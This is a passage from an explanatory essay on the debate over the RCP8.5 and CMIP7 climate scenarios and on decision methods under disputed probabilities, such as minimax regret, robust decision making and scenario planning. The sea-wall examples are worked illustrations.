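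Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions*, disagreed. Part of the match came from two errors that cancelled out, because emissions from deforestation and other land use were higher than in RCP8.5 while emissions from fossil fuels were lower. A running total is also slow to show a difference in yearly emissions. If emissions grow by 2% a year in a scenario but stay constant in reality, after 15 years the scenario's yearly emissions are 35% too high but its total is only 18% too high. A close match in 2020 is therefore weak evidence about 2100, by which time RCP8.5 assumes several times as much coal use.

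Roger Pielke Jr., Matthew Burgess and Justin Ritchie tried in 2022 to identify the scenarios that still looked plausible. They kept those from the IPCC's collections whose growth in fossil fuel emissions best matched data for 2005 to 2020 and the International Energy Agency's projections to 2050. The remaining scenarios led to between 2 and 3 °C of warming in 2100, with a median of 2.2 °C.

This is good evidence against RCP8.5, but the median again comes only from counting published scenarios, and the test doesn't cover anything after 2050. A scenario could pass by matching the agency's projections until 2050 and assuming very strict climate policy afterwards.

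### The scenarios of 2026

Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the new CMIP7 scenarios, accepted much of this criticism. They call emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible, citing cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emission trends. SSP5-8.5 reached a similar forcing to RCP8.5 with a small, rich population instead of a large, poor one, but it also relied on a huge expansion of coal.

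Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the new set with the old one:

| | Previous set (SSPs) | New set (CMIP7) |
|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100, lowest scenario | 1.5 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Warming in 2100, highest scenario | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C |

The Medium scenario, in which today's policies continue, reaches 2.9 °C. The top of the range stayed between 4.6 and 4.9 °C through three rounds of IPCC assessments and has now fallen for the first time in four generations of scenarios.

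In May 2026, Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimated in *On the death of RCP8.5* that policy and technology had lowered expected warming by about 0.7 °C. They compared a preliminary version of the Medium scenario with the average of the older scenarios without new climate policy, which gave about 3.5 °C. The estimate is rough because, as they admit, nobody knows where emissions would otherwise have gone. A comparison with RCP8.5 would have given 1.7 °C, but it would again have treated RCP8.5 as the expected outcome. The "business as usual" label therefore exaggerated both the danger of doing nothing and the progress since 2011.

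### The political reaction

The White House had already criticized federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 in a May 2025 executive order on "gold-standard science", which listed that use as an example of misleading science. The order described the scenario's assumptions, including coal use beyond estimates of recoverable reserves, as "highly unlikely", and objected to presenting the scenario as a likely outcome.

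The objection to treating RCP8.5 as a likely outcome was sound, and Hausfather and Peters had made it five years earlier. The argument about reserves is weaker, because reserves include only known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that even their new High scenario uses considerably more fossil fuel than today's reserves. They still consider it plausible because total resources, including undiscovered and more expensive deposits, are much larger.

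On 16 May 2026 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Three days later, in *Factcheck*, published by the climate news website Carbon Brief, McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) pointed out that the IPCC had made no such admission and does not develop the scenarios. They also said that Trump had misunderstood the purpose of RCP8.5, because scenarios are not predictions. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, adds that the revision of the scenarios was regularly scheduled and partly reflected the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels.

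The designers of RCP8.5 required every pathway to be plausible, so they could have misjudged its plausibility even though it could not be wrong as a forecast. Experts still disagree about whether it was plausible. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new set, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that climate action had since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues think a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, although a doubling was possible. The original judgment can't be stated exactly because nobody published a probability in 2011.

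In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed removing most references to RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, which federal agencies use for planning. *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) called this a serious mistake.

### Likely emissions and likely warming

People in this dispute often confuse the probability of an emissions path with the probability of a level of warming. Both sides could be right, because the climate's response to emissions is uncertain, and very high warming can be possible even if very high emissions are implausible.

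For SSP5-8.5, the IPCC's best estimate of warming late this century was 4.4 °C. For the new High scenario, McSweeney and colleagues give a central estimate of 3.3 °C and a range of 2.5 to 4.4 °C, so the top of the new range matches the old best estimate. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that even the preliminary Medium scenario has about a 2% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100.

A simple calculation shows how much each path contributes to the chance of 4 °C. The weights in the following table are invented, and the chances for SSP5-8.5 and High are rough estimates that treat the published ranges as 90% ranges.

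| Emissions path | Weight | Chance of 4 °C or more | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% |
| High | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Lower | 39.5% | About 0% | About 0% |

The total is about 2.7%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from High and Medium. Giving no weight to SSP5-8.5, the old top scenario, would lower the total only to 2.3%. So with these weights, a government that removed that scenario still could not dismiss the damage that 4 °C of warming would do.

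The likelihood of the emissions path still matters. If SSP5-8.5 had a weight of 5%, it would contribute 3.5 percentage points to the chance of 4 °C, more than the High and Medium scenarios together. The fall in expected emissions has therefore made 4 °C much less likely, and studies that used only RCP8.5 gave a poor picture of the average risk.

### Is the new High scenario plausible?

Modelling teams released the final data for the new scenarios around the start of September 2026, and the argument soon moved to the High scenario. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, complained that its designers had released no formal analysis of its plausibility, and did one. In High, coal use in 2100 is 1.5 times today's level, which Pielke considers extreme and unlikely but plausible.

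Pielke's main criticism concerns the amount of carbon released per unit of energy, which fell by about 0.4% a year between 1900 and 2024. At that rate, it would fall from 0.516 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year today to 0.370 in 2100. In the High scenario, the amount falls at the historical rate until 2050 but hardly falls after that, ending the century at 0.471. Pielke finds this implausible but would like to hear the justification.

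The result depends on which part of the past a forecaster extends. In Pielke's figures, the value fell from 0.554 in 1990 to 0.516 in 2024, about 0.2% a year. At that slower rate it would reach 0.44 in 2100, and High would be 7% above it. This makes High look less strange, especially since it assumes that governments abandon climate policies.

Van Vuuren and colleagues had already suggested why clean energy might stall, giving reasons such as local opposition to wind farms and shortages of materials for batteries and solar panels. These obstacles could explain a slowdown, but not why it would start around 2050. Pielke is right that a published analysis would help, because without one readers have to trust the designers' judgment.

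A second dispute followed within weeks. On 22 September, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that today's policies give about even odds of 3 °C by 2100 and a 25% chance of more than 4 °C by 2150. They called these results "forecasts". Pielke (2026) replied in *Fool Us Once* that the results are projections that depend on a scenario. The emissions after 2100 come from simple extensions that the designers added to study the climate's long-term behaviour, not from an energy model.

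Pielke's objection is correct, because the 25% is the chance of 4 °C if emissions follow the Medium scenario and its extension for the next 125 years. But Hausfather and Wallace-Wells have good reason to look beyond 2100, since warming continues as long as the world emits more carbon dioxide than it removes. Total carbon dioxide emissions by 2150 in the High scenario are about the same as those by 2100 in RCP8.5, so similar warming could arrive half a century later on that path.

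### Would a probability have helped?

Schneider warned in 2001 that users would supply their own probabilities if experts did not, and this is largely what happened with RCP8.5. Hundreds of papers in effect treated the scenario as highly probable, which its designers had never intended.

Even a rough probability would have made that misreading harder. If the designers of RCP8.5 had published a 10% chance of emissions at least that high, nobody could reasonably have called the scenario the expected outcome. The same would be true of 35%, the highest later estimate, since lower emissions would still be almost twice as likely.

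A probability assigned in 2011 might have been badly wrong, however. World emissions had just grown by 30% in ten years and coal use by nearly 50%. At that rate, emissions would have risen more than tenfold by 2100 (1.3⁹ = 10.6), so the tripling in RCP8.5 would have seemed modest. Researchers also keep using climate simulations for years after the scenarios are designed, so an outdated probability could have stayed in use as long as the "business as usual" label did.

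Users might have ignored a probability too, as they ignored the written warning. But better labels have not stopped people from reading scenarios as forecasts. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not "business as usual" and that nobody should consider Medium the "most likely" scenario. Three weeks after the final data came out, newspaper readers still saw the odds of 3 °C under the Medium scenario presented as a forecast.

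## How can decisions be made when probabilities are disputed?

A port authority has to build its sea wall before anyone knows which emissions path the world will follow, and probably before experts agree on how likely each path is. It can choose the wall that **maximises expected value**, or equivalently minimises expected cost. To do this, it gives each future a probability, multiplies the cost of each wall in each future by that probability, and picks the wall with the lowest total. Alternatively, it can seek **robustness** by choosing a wall that does acceptably well across many futures.

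### Three walls and three futures

The following invented table gives the total cost of three walls, including construction and later flood damage, in millions of dollars:

| Defence | Low sea-level rise | Medium rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Medium wall | 50 | 50 | 110 |
| High wall | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) reports that decision theorists agree on rejecting any **dominated** option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This rule doesn't eliminate any of the walls, because each is the cheapest in one of the futures.

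Suppose that one engineer gives low, medium and high rise probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Their expected costs are:

| Defence | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 50 | 100 |
| Medium wall | 56 | 74 |
| High wall | 90 | 90 |

The first engineer would build the low wall and the second the medium one.

The American statistician Leonard Savage described a rule in 1951 that needs no probabilities. The **regret** of an option in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. **Minimax regret** selects the option whose largest regret is smallest:

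| Defence | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 10 | 110 | 110 |
| Medium wall | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| High wall | 70 | 40 | 0 | 70 |

This rule selects the medium wall. It differs from **maximin**, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. Maximin selects the high wall because its worst-case cost, 90 million, is the lowest. It does not count the 70 million that the port would waste if the sea hardly rose. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes minimax regret as less conservative than maximin.

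### The probability at which the choice flips

Both engineers consider low rise twice as likely as medium rise, and disagree only about the chance of high rise, *p*. The expected costs are

low wall: 33.3 × (1 − *p*) + 200*p*

medium wall: 50 × (1 − *p*) + 110*p*

high wall: 90

The low and medium walls have the same expected cost when *p* is 16%, and the medium and high walls do when it is 67%. Two engineers who put *p* at 20% and 60% would therefore both choose the medium wall, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three. Someone who puts *p* at 10% would prefer the low wall, but would expect to lose only 6 million if the others chose the medium one.

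The engineers don't need to agree on the ratio of low to medium rise. If *p* is above 25%, the medium wall beats the low one however they divide the remaining probability. The medium wall also beats the high one whenever *p* is below 67%, because the medium wall costs 50 million with either low or medium rise. So they can choose the medium wall if they agree that the chance of high rise is between 25% and 67%.

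A panel that can't agree on one value can also work with a **set of probabilities**. If the set contains every value of *p* from 10% to 40%, the low wall has an expected cost between 50 and 100 million and the medium wall between 56 and 74 million. No single wall is best for every value in the set. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the cautious rule of choosing the option with the best expected result when each option is evaluated under the probabilities in the set least favourable to it. The medium wall is again the choice. The rule is the same as maximising expected value when the set contains one probability distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible distribution, so a wider set makes the decision more cautious.

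### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve far more than three futures, and planners rarely know at the start which ones matter. Lempert and colleagues' alternative to "predict-then-act" finds them by computer, in a procedure called **robust decision making**. Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, describes how it worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California:

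1. **Propose a plan.** The agency started with its 2005 plan, which aimed to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600% by 2025. Workshops with local people helped to set the goals and list the uncertainties.
2. **Run many futures.** Analysts simulated the plan up to 2030 in 200 futures with different weather, demand and progress on the agency's projects. Other studies run thousands.
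3. **Find out when the plan fails.** A search algorithm looked for what the futures with water shortages had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in how much of it the agency captured as groundwater, and a recycling programme that missed its target. The plan was in serious danger only if all three happened together.
4. **Revise the plan and compare.** The analysts tested additions such as more efficient water use. These reduced the shortages in bad conditions, but could leave the agency with too much water in good ones.

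The analysts needed a probability only at this point. They calculated that the agency should invest in efficiency immediately if the chance of the bad combination was above 25%. The best estimate was 30%, too close to that threshold to decide the question, so they went back to the first step and designed plans that the agency could adjust later.

The third step also requires judgment. In another of Lempert's examples, analysts tested 384 combinations of progress in low-carbon technology to find out when an American climate target would become very expensive. They could describe the expensive cases in three ways:

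| Technologies that make poor progress | Share of matching cases that were expensive | Share of all expensive cases included |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 94% | 58% |

A short description produces many false alarms, while a detailed one misses many failures. Lempert also admits that much of the evidence for the method's benefits comes from watching individual projects, and he calls for more rigorous tests.

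### Plans that change later

An **adaptive plan** specifies what to do now, what to monitor, and which observation will trigger the next step. The port authority could build a low wall on wide foundations and raise it once the sea reaches a certain level. Suppose this costs 30, 55 and 100 million in the three futures. The expandable wall is never the cheapest, but its largest regret is only 10 million. If low rise is still twice as likely as medium, the expandable wall has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of high rise is between 5% and 84%, so people who disagree about that chance within this range can still choose the same wall.

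*Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (Lempert and Schlesinger, 2000) reports a similar result for emissions. It compares making no early cuts, holding emissions near their 1990 level until mid-century, and an adaptive strategy that starts between the two and can cut emissions faster if climate damage rises or cuts become cheaper. On average, the adaptive strategy did significantly better than either fixed policy unless forecasts were about 95% accurate.

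But triggers can fail, because natural fluctuations in the climate may hide a dangerous trend until it is too late or make a government overreact to a few bad years. Lempert and Schlesinger found that a government making small early cuts in emissions could partly compensate by acting on weaker evidence of damage. They also warned against using emissions as the trigger, because in the short run economic growth affects emissions more than climate policy does.

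Israel's government considered adaptive plans when deciding how to obtain natural gas. Four strategies combined offshore production and imports of liquefied gas in different ways, and the best choice depended mainly on which source turned out cheaper. Since nobody could predict this, the analysts favoured developing the offshore fields and preparing an import terminal without finishing it. They also considered the possibility that gas supplies from Egypt would end, but this didn't change the ranking of the strategies, so the ministers didn't need to estimate how likely it was.

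Someone who prefers to compare options by expected value can include adaptive plans among those options. Adaptive plans are therefore a reason to look for more flexible options, but not to give up probabilities.

### Do robust methods hide probabilities?

Bayesians represent uncertainty with probabilities and usually choose the option with the highest expected value. They object that choosing which futures to include in a regret analysis is itself a judgment of likelihood. If the port authority leaves out high sea-level rise, the low wall's largest regret falls from 110 million to 10 million, and the low wall is then the minimax-regret choice.

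Counting futures causes a similar problem. Judging a plan robust because it succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulations means treating the simulations as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss the general worry that a measure of robustness is implicitly a probability measure, but suggest it may be answerable. Ben-Haim (2011), an engineer who developed another robust method, argues that a preference for robustness can be justified without assumptions about probability, but concedes that his arguments won't convince every reasonable person.

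A more practical reply is that including a future takes less knowledge than giving it an exact probability. This argument works well when planners only want to find out where a plan fails, but less well for minimax regret, where a single improbable future can determine the choice.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, accept that decision theory gives no guidance on which futures to include, and propose giving each future a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of simply including or excluding it. Like Shackle's ratings of surprise, the degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. In one version, the planner multiplies the regret in each future by that future's degree. If low and medium rise have degree 1, the medium wall is the better choice once high rise has a degree above 30/110, or about 0.27.

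This prevents a remote possibility from counting as much as an ordinary one. But it is hard to see what evidence would justify a degree of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and nobody could check whether the chosen degree was well calibrated. Dominitz and Manski themselves want research on whether decision makers find the idea useful.

Bayesians also object that regret depends on which options are considered. Suppose the port could move its buildings inland. Moving would cost 150 million with low or medium rise, but only 30 million with high rise, because the national government would then pay most of the bill. The medium wall's largest regret increases to 80 million (110 − 30), while the high wall's stays at 70 million. Minimax regret now selects the high wall, although the costs of the three walls haven't changed and the port still won't move.

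Dominitz and Manski don't value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake, because they want to help people with the decisions they actually face. That is a fair answer if the list of options is fixed, but robust decision making encourages people to keep adding to it, so a contractor could change the result by proposing something that nobody wants. Planners can at least check whether their choice changes when they remove the unattractive options. Ranking options by expected cost avoids the problem, because adding an option doesn't change the expected cost of the others.

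Another solution is to choose an option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which voters can approve of several candidates. Here the futures are the voters and the options are the candidates. The result depends on what counts as good enough, so two people who both want a robust wall can disagree about which one to build. If the standard is a total cost of no more than 100 million, only the high wall meets it in all three futures. If the standard is a regret of no more than 30 million, only the medium wall does.

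### Emissions cuts, Swiss heating and bank loans

Several studies in 2026 applied minimax regret to climate decisions. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, published in July, Rennels and colleagues assembled 100 climate-economy models, worked out the best emissions path for each, and tested every path in every model. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, earlier than most of the others. Its expected peak warming averaged 2.2 °C across the models and never exceeded 2.6 °C, whereas some combinations of path and model reached 5 °C.

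Cutting emissions too slowly caused more regret than cutting them too fast. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount led, on average, to four times as much regret as emitting that much less. The largest regrets came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the result depends heavily on the decision to include those models. Economists still disagree about that effect.

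When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every model the same probability and maximised expected welfare, emissions reached zero nearly thirty years later. They attribute the faster cuts to aversion to regret, but another of their results makes this doubtful. Minimising the average regret, rather than the maximum, also gave a date of 2050. A path's average regret is the average of the best possible results minus the path's own average result. The first average is the same for every path, so minimising average regret with equal weights should select the same path as maximising average welfare. In the wall example, both select the medium wall. The thirty-year gap may therefore arise because the researchers set up the two calculations differently. For example, the path that maximised expected welfare was not one of the 100 candidates. The study also leaves out learning, so its paths never change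 in response to new evidence.

Wiest, Turan and colleagues (2026), in *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty*, published in November, studied how Switzerland could reach net-zero emissions by 2050. They calculated the cheapest pathway in each of 1,000 scenarios, which varied in population, the economy, technology costs, import prices, behaviour, climate and weather. They grouped the results into six typical states of the energy system, which formed 20 different sequences, and tested three of the sequences in every scenario. One keeps gas boilers and removes the remaining carbon dioxide, another electrifies heating early, and the third switches from gas to electricity late. The regrets below are in billions of Swiss francs:

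| Strategy | Share of scenarios in which it was best | Average regret | Average of worst tenth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and carbon removal | 54% | 2.4 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| Early electrification | 39% | 3.2 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Late switch | 7% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 11.6 |

Each strategy performs best on a different measure of regret. The late switch is rarely the best choice, but it has the lowest average regret in the worst tenth of scenarios. Technology costs make the most difference. High costs favour gas, while low costs favour early electrification.

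Wiest and colleagues say that reliable probability distributions are lacking, yet their averages give all 1,000 scenarios equal weight. Of the three measures of regret, only the largest regret doesn't depend on this weighting. The regrets may also be too small, because the model is given each scenario's future prices and demand in advance and adjusts to them as far as the strategy allows. Even so, the average regrets are only 0.5 to 0.6% of the total cost of the transition, and 99% of the cheapest pathways are in the same state in 2030. Swiss planners can therefore start without settling which strategy is best, but they can't delay that choice much beyond 2030, because the best system for 2050 depends on the path they take up to 2035.

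The benefit of a robust choice can be tiny. *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity* (Palaisti, 2026) applied minimax regret to bank lending across 16 American industries. It used four scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and regulators that does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. Compared with weighting the scenarios equally, minimax regret reduced the largest regret by 29%, or about $280,000 on $100 billion of new loans. The safest industries were mostly the same across the scenarios, and the main change was to divide some of the lending between entertainment and car companies. Palaisti points out that the method helps only when the scenarios rank the options differently.

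### Which decisions need a distribution?

Estimating the social cost of carbon requires a probability distribution because it is the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide across possible futures. Minimax regret can help a government choose a carbon tax, but it can't be used to estimate that average.

Investors need probability distributions to value companies, as Rebonato and colleagues argued. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Assessing the RCP / SSP Framework for Financial Decision Making* adds that financial firms also use likelihoods to estimate how much capital they need in case of rare losses. They can't use a few scenarios without probabilities to estimate how widely outcomes might vary. Probabilities also help firms check the scenarios. For example, the institute found that four of the five SSPs had a world population in 2100 below the 20th percentile of the UN's projections.

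Expected values are easiest to defend when people can estimate how often something happens. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes a cost-benefit analysis of flood basins on the Danube in Bavaria. The analysis assumes that serious floods occur with a frequency of 2% a year and that future damage counts for 2% less with each year of delay. At those rates, the present value of the expected damage from all future floods is about equal to the damage from one flood, so a basin that prevented all future flood damage would be worth building if it cost less than that amount. The analysis also assigns probability distributions to 14 uncertain quantities in the flood model.

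Parson, Burkett and colleagues (2007), in *Global-Change Scenarios*, note that designers of coastal infrastructure may need probabilities for sea level and storm surges. These designers can reasonably ignore very high emissions if they expect governments to prevent such emissions. A government choosing its own climate policy can't do the same. If it leaves out high emissions because it expects strict policies, and then concludes from the remaining scenarios that strict policies are unnecessary, it contradicts itself.

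## Can scenarios and probabilities be combined?

A port authority could use probabilities to decide how much to spend on a sea wall, and scenarios to think of dangers it had overlooked. Several research groups have tried to combine the two, but most scenario planners have kept them apart, because they write scenarios to change how people think and worry that probabilities would lead readers to ignore the less likely futures.

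### What scenario planners wanted

When Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at RAND, no two countries had ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so he could not calculate odds from past wars. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) write in *A Better Crystal Ball* that Kahn offered scenarios as "ersatz experience", invented case histories that officials could learn from in place of real ones.

Pierre Wack, who led this work at Shell from 1971 to 1981, had first tried Kahn's approach at the company's French subsidiary. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes an early exercise that combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. The four scenarios were of little use because they restated obvious uncertainties and suggested conflicting strategies.

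Wack's team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, and Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so both had reason to limit production. In September 1972, a year before the oil crisis, the team showed Shell's top managers scenarios in which supply was disrupted and prices rose sharply. But at most a third of the company's main decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that scenarios had to change managers' "mental model" of the oil market. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026), Shell's later scenarios had more influence, partly because senior leaders took more responsibility for them.

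Wack thought looking for better forecasts was a mistake, but he still relied on judgments of likelihood. His team at Shell considered a supply disruption the most likely outcome, and wrote a "three-miracles" scenario to show managers how improbable their expectations were. In that scenario, companies found enough oil everywhere, producing countries sold as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident interrupted supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of having the necessary reserves. If there were four provinces with independent chances, the probability that all four had enough would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

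### Do scenarios improve judgment?

*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, calls evidence that scenario planning affects executives' judgment "almost nonexistent" and says that the few experiments conflict.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments by the same team, in which experts judged long-range investments in their own field. Using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall. But experts became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had used, and less favourable if it was not. Scenarios therefore change people's minds, so whoever chooses the scenarios can influence the decision. The experiments don't show that scenarios improve judgment, because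 nobody yet knows which investments will turn out well.

The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a US government forecasting tournament, trained some forecasters in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes it as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. The scenario lessons also taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up to 100%, so the project did not test scenarios alone.

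Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, argue for more controlled experiments on scenario planning. Until there are more, the main evidence for its benefits is success stories such as Shell's, and companies whose scenarios failed have less reason to publicise them.

### Morgan and Keith's critique

In 2008 the energy researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines without probabilities make people overconfident. They thought storylines were more likely to narrow the range of futures that readers consider than to widen it, which is what scenario writers hope to do.

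Part of the problem is that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Suppose that a story about high emissions has five steps: governments abandon climate policy, economic growth speeds up, batteries stay expensive, countries reopen coal mines, and nobody finds a cheap way to capture carbon. If each step has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is

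0.7⁵ = 0.17

Each step seems likely, so readers may think the story is likely too, but it has only about a one-in-six chance.

A **conjunction error** is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The break alone must be at least as likely as both events together, but the typical answers were 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for both, because the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

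A vivid story can also make people forget other ways to reach the same outcome. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several common causes, people should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but raised it only to 14%. Someone who has read one detailed account of how emissions could reach 80 billion tonnes may similarly underestimate the chance of reaching that level another way.

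People who give probabilities are often overconfident too. In laboratory studies summarised in the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value of quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value fell outside those ranges between 5% and 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Replacing scenarios with probabilities would not by itself eliminate overconfidence, but it would make overconfidence measurable.

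### Why a single storyline has no useful probability

The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, where Morgan worked, also points out one strictly correct argument against giving the SRES scenarios probabilities, which SRES's developers apparently never made. A storyline turned into numbers is a single path, and Wheatcroft and colleagues noted that the world will almost certainly not follow such a path exactly.

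Suppose that emissions in 2100 are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 50 billion tonnes. The chance that they fall between 35 and 45 billion is 20%. For a band from 39.5 to 40.5 billion it is 2%, and for exactly 40 billion it is zero. A 40-billion scenario therefore has a meaningful probability only once someone chooses how wide a band it represents.

This argument rules out probabilities for single paths, but not for the outcomes most users care about. The port authority wants to know how likely the sea is to rise by more than a metre, not whether the world will follow a storyline exactly.

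### The defenders' reply

Scenario planners answer that their critics are using the wrong standard, and that a scenario succeeds if it leads people to notice something they would otherwise have missed, whether or not it comes true. Robinson, who reviewed a draft of *Global-Change Scenarios* for the US government, objected that its discussion of attaching probabilities to scenarios presented one view of the role of science as uncontroversial.

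Some defenders add that predictions discourage people from trying to shape the future. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that predictions "close off the future", while looking at several possible futures helps people choose the one they want. This is a reasonable objection to a single confident prediction, but a 70% chance of high emissions leaves a 30% chance of avoiding them, which might persuade people to try. Pérez-Ortiz also counts forecasting by skilled amateurs and betting markets as useful tools, but warns that their forecasts could be self-fulfilling.

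Storylines can also describe incomes and governments, which probability ranges for emissions leave out. Someone studying flood damage needs this information as well as emissions, because a flood of the same depth does much more harm in a poor town than in a rich one. However, in another review of the same draft, Morgan suggested that people made little use of the details in the SRES storylines because nobody could work out what to do with them.

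In experiments by Phadnis and colleagues, using several scenarios did not make experts more confident overall, which gives the defenders some support. The history of RCP8.5 supports the critics, since many readers singled it out and treated it as the expected future. Scenarios probably do less harm in a workshop, where planners can make people compare several, than in published research, where readers can choose one. Even some futurists want more judgment about likelihood. FARSIGHT, a Danish futures studies magazine, says some scenarios are more plausible than others and that futurists should assess this when they can.

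### Probabilities for ranges, with stories as illustrations

The most direct way to combine the two is to give the probabilities to ranges and use stories to show how each range could come about. In this invented example, the ranges cover all possible world emissions in 2100:

| Emissions (billion tonnes) | Probability | Stories that could lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 45% | Strict climate policy, or very cheap solar power and batteries without it |
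| 20 to 40 | 40% | Weak policy and slow growth, or strong policy in rich countries only |
| Above 40 | 15% | A return to coal, or very fast growth powered by gas |

The 15% is the probability of the whole range, including routes that nobody has thought of, and neither story in that row has a probability of its own. Giving at least two stories for each range reminds readers that there is more than one way to reach it. Someone has to estimate the probabilities, so all the disagreements between published distributions for 2100 apply to this method too.

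In *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (2008), van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues took the more cautious approach of keeping the SRES storylines and estimating a probability distribution for emissions within each one. These distributions show how much emissions could vary even if the broad story came true. But the researchers did not assign probabilities to the storylines themselves, so the results cannot give an overall chance of high emissions.

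In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan suggests that forecasts many decades ahead should switch to simpler models as the assumptions behind the detailed ones become less reliable. The last stage gives only upper and lower bounds based on basic principles such as the conservation of energy. Morgan does not want to make a model "more and more complex as I become less and less certain". Bounds are easier to defend than a full probability distribution, but they don't show which outcomes between them are more likely.

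### Cross-impact methods

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed **cross-impact analysis** in the 1960s to deal with developments that affect one another. Experts estimate how likely each development is, and how that would change if another one happened. Suppose that they give a high carbon price a 40% chance. They think that the world has a 70% chance of giving up coal with a high price and a 20% chance without one. The overall chance of giving up coal must then be

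(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.40

If the same experts had said 60% when asked about coal alone, their answers would contradict each other, and they would have to change at least one.

The amount of judgment required grows quickly with the number of developments. Ten developments form 45 pairs, and they can happen or not happen in 1,024 combinations. Even if experts agree on the probabilities for every pair, these usually don't determine the probability of each combination, because three developments together can have effects that don't appear in any pair.

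Ross used a version called cross-impact balance, which replaces the probabilities with scores and looks for consistent combinations. In 2012 Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied it to SRES. They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency, and that SRES underrepresented one consistent type of future, in which the world relied heavily on carbon-intensive energy.

Scoring combinations of outcomes for consistency is a useful check on scenario writers, who may overlook a combination because it makes a less appealing story. But a consistent future can still be very unlikely. For example, consistency scores could not have shown how likely renewable energy was to become as cheap as it did.

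### Assessing whether societies could change fast enough

The *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook*, which Anita Engels and colleagues at the University of Hamburg help to produce, assesses the social plausibility of climate futures. The researchers look for evidence that societies are moving towards a low-emissions path, not just whether such a path is technically possible.

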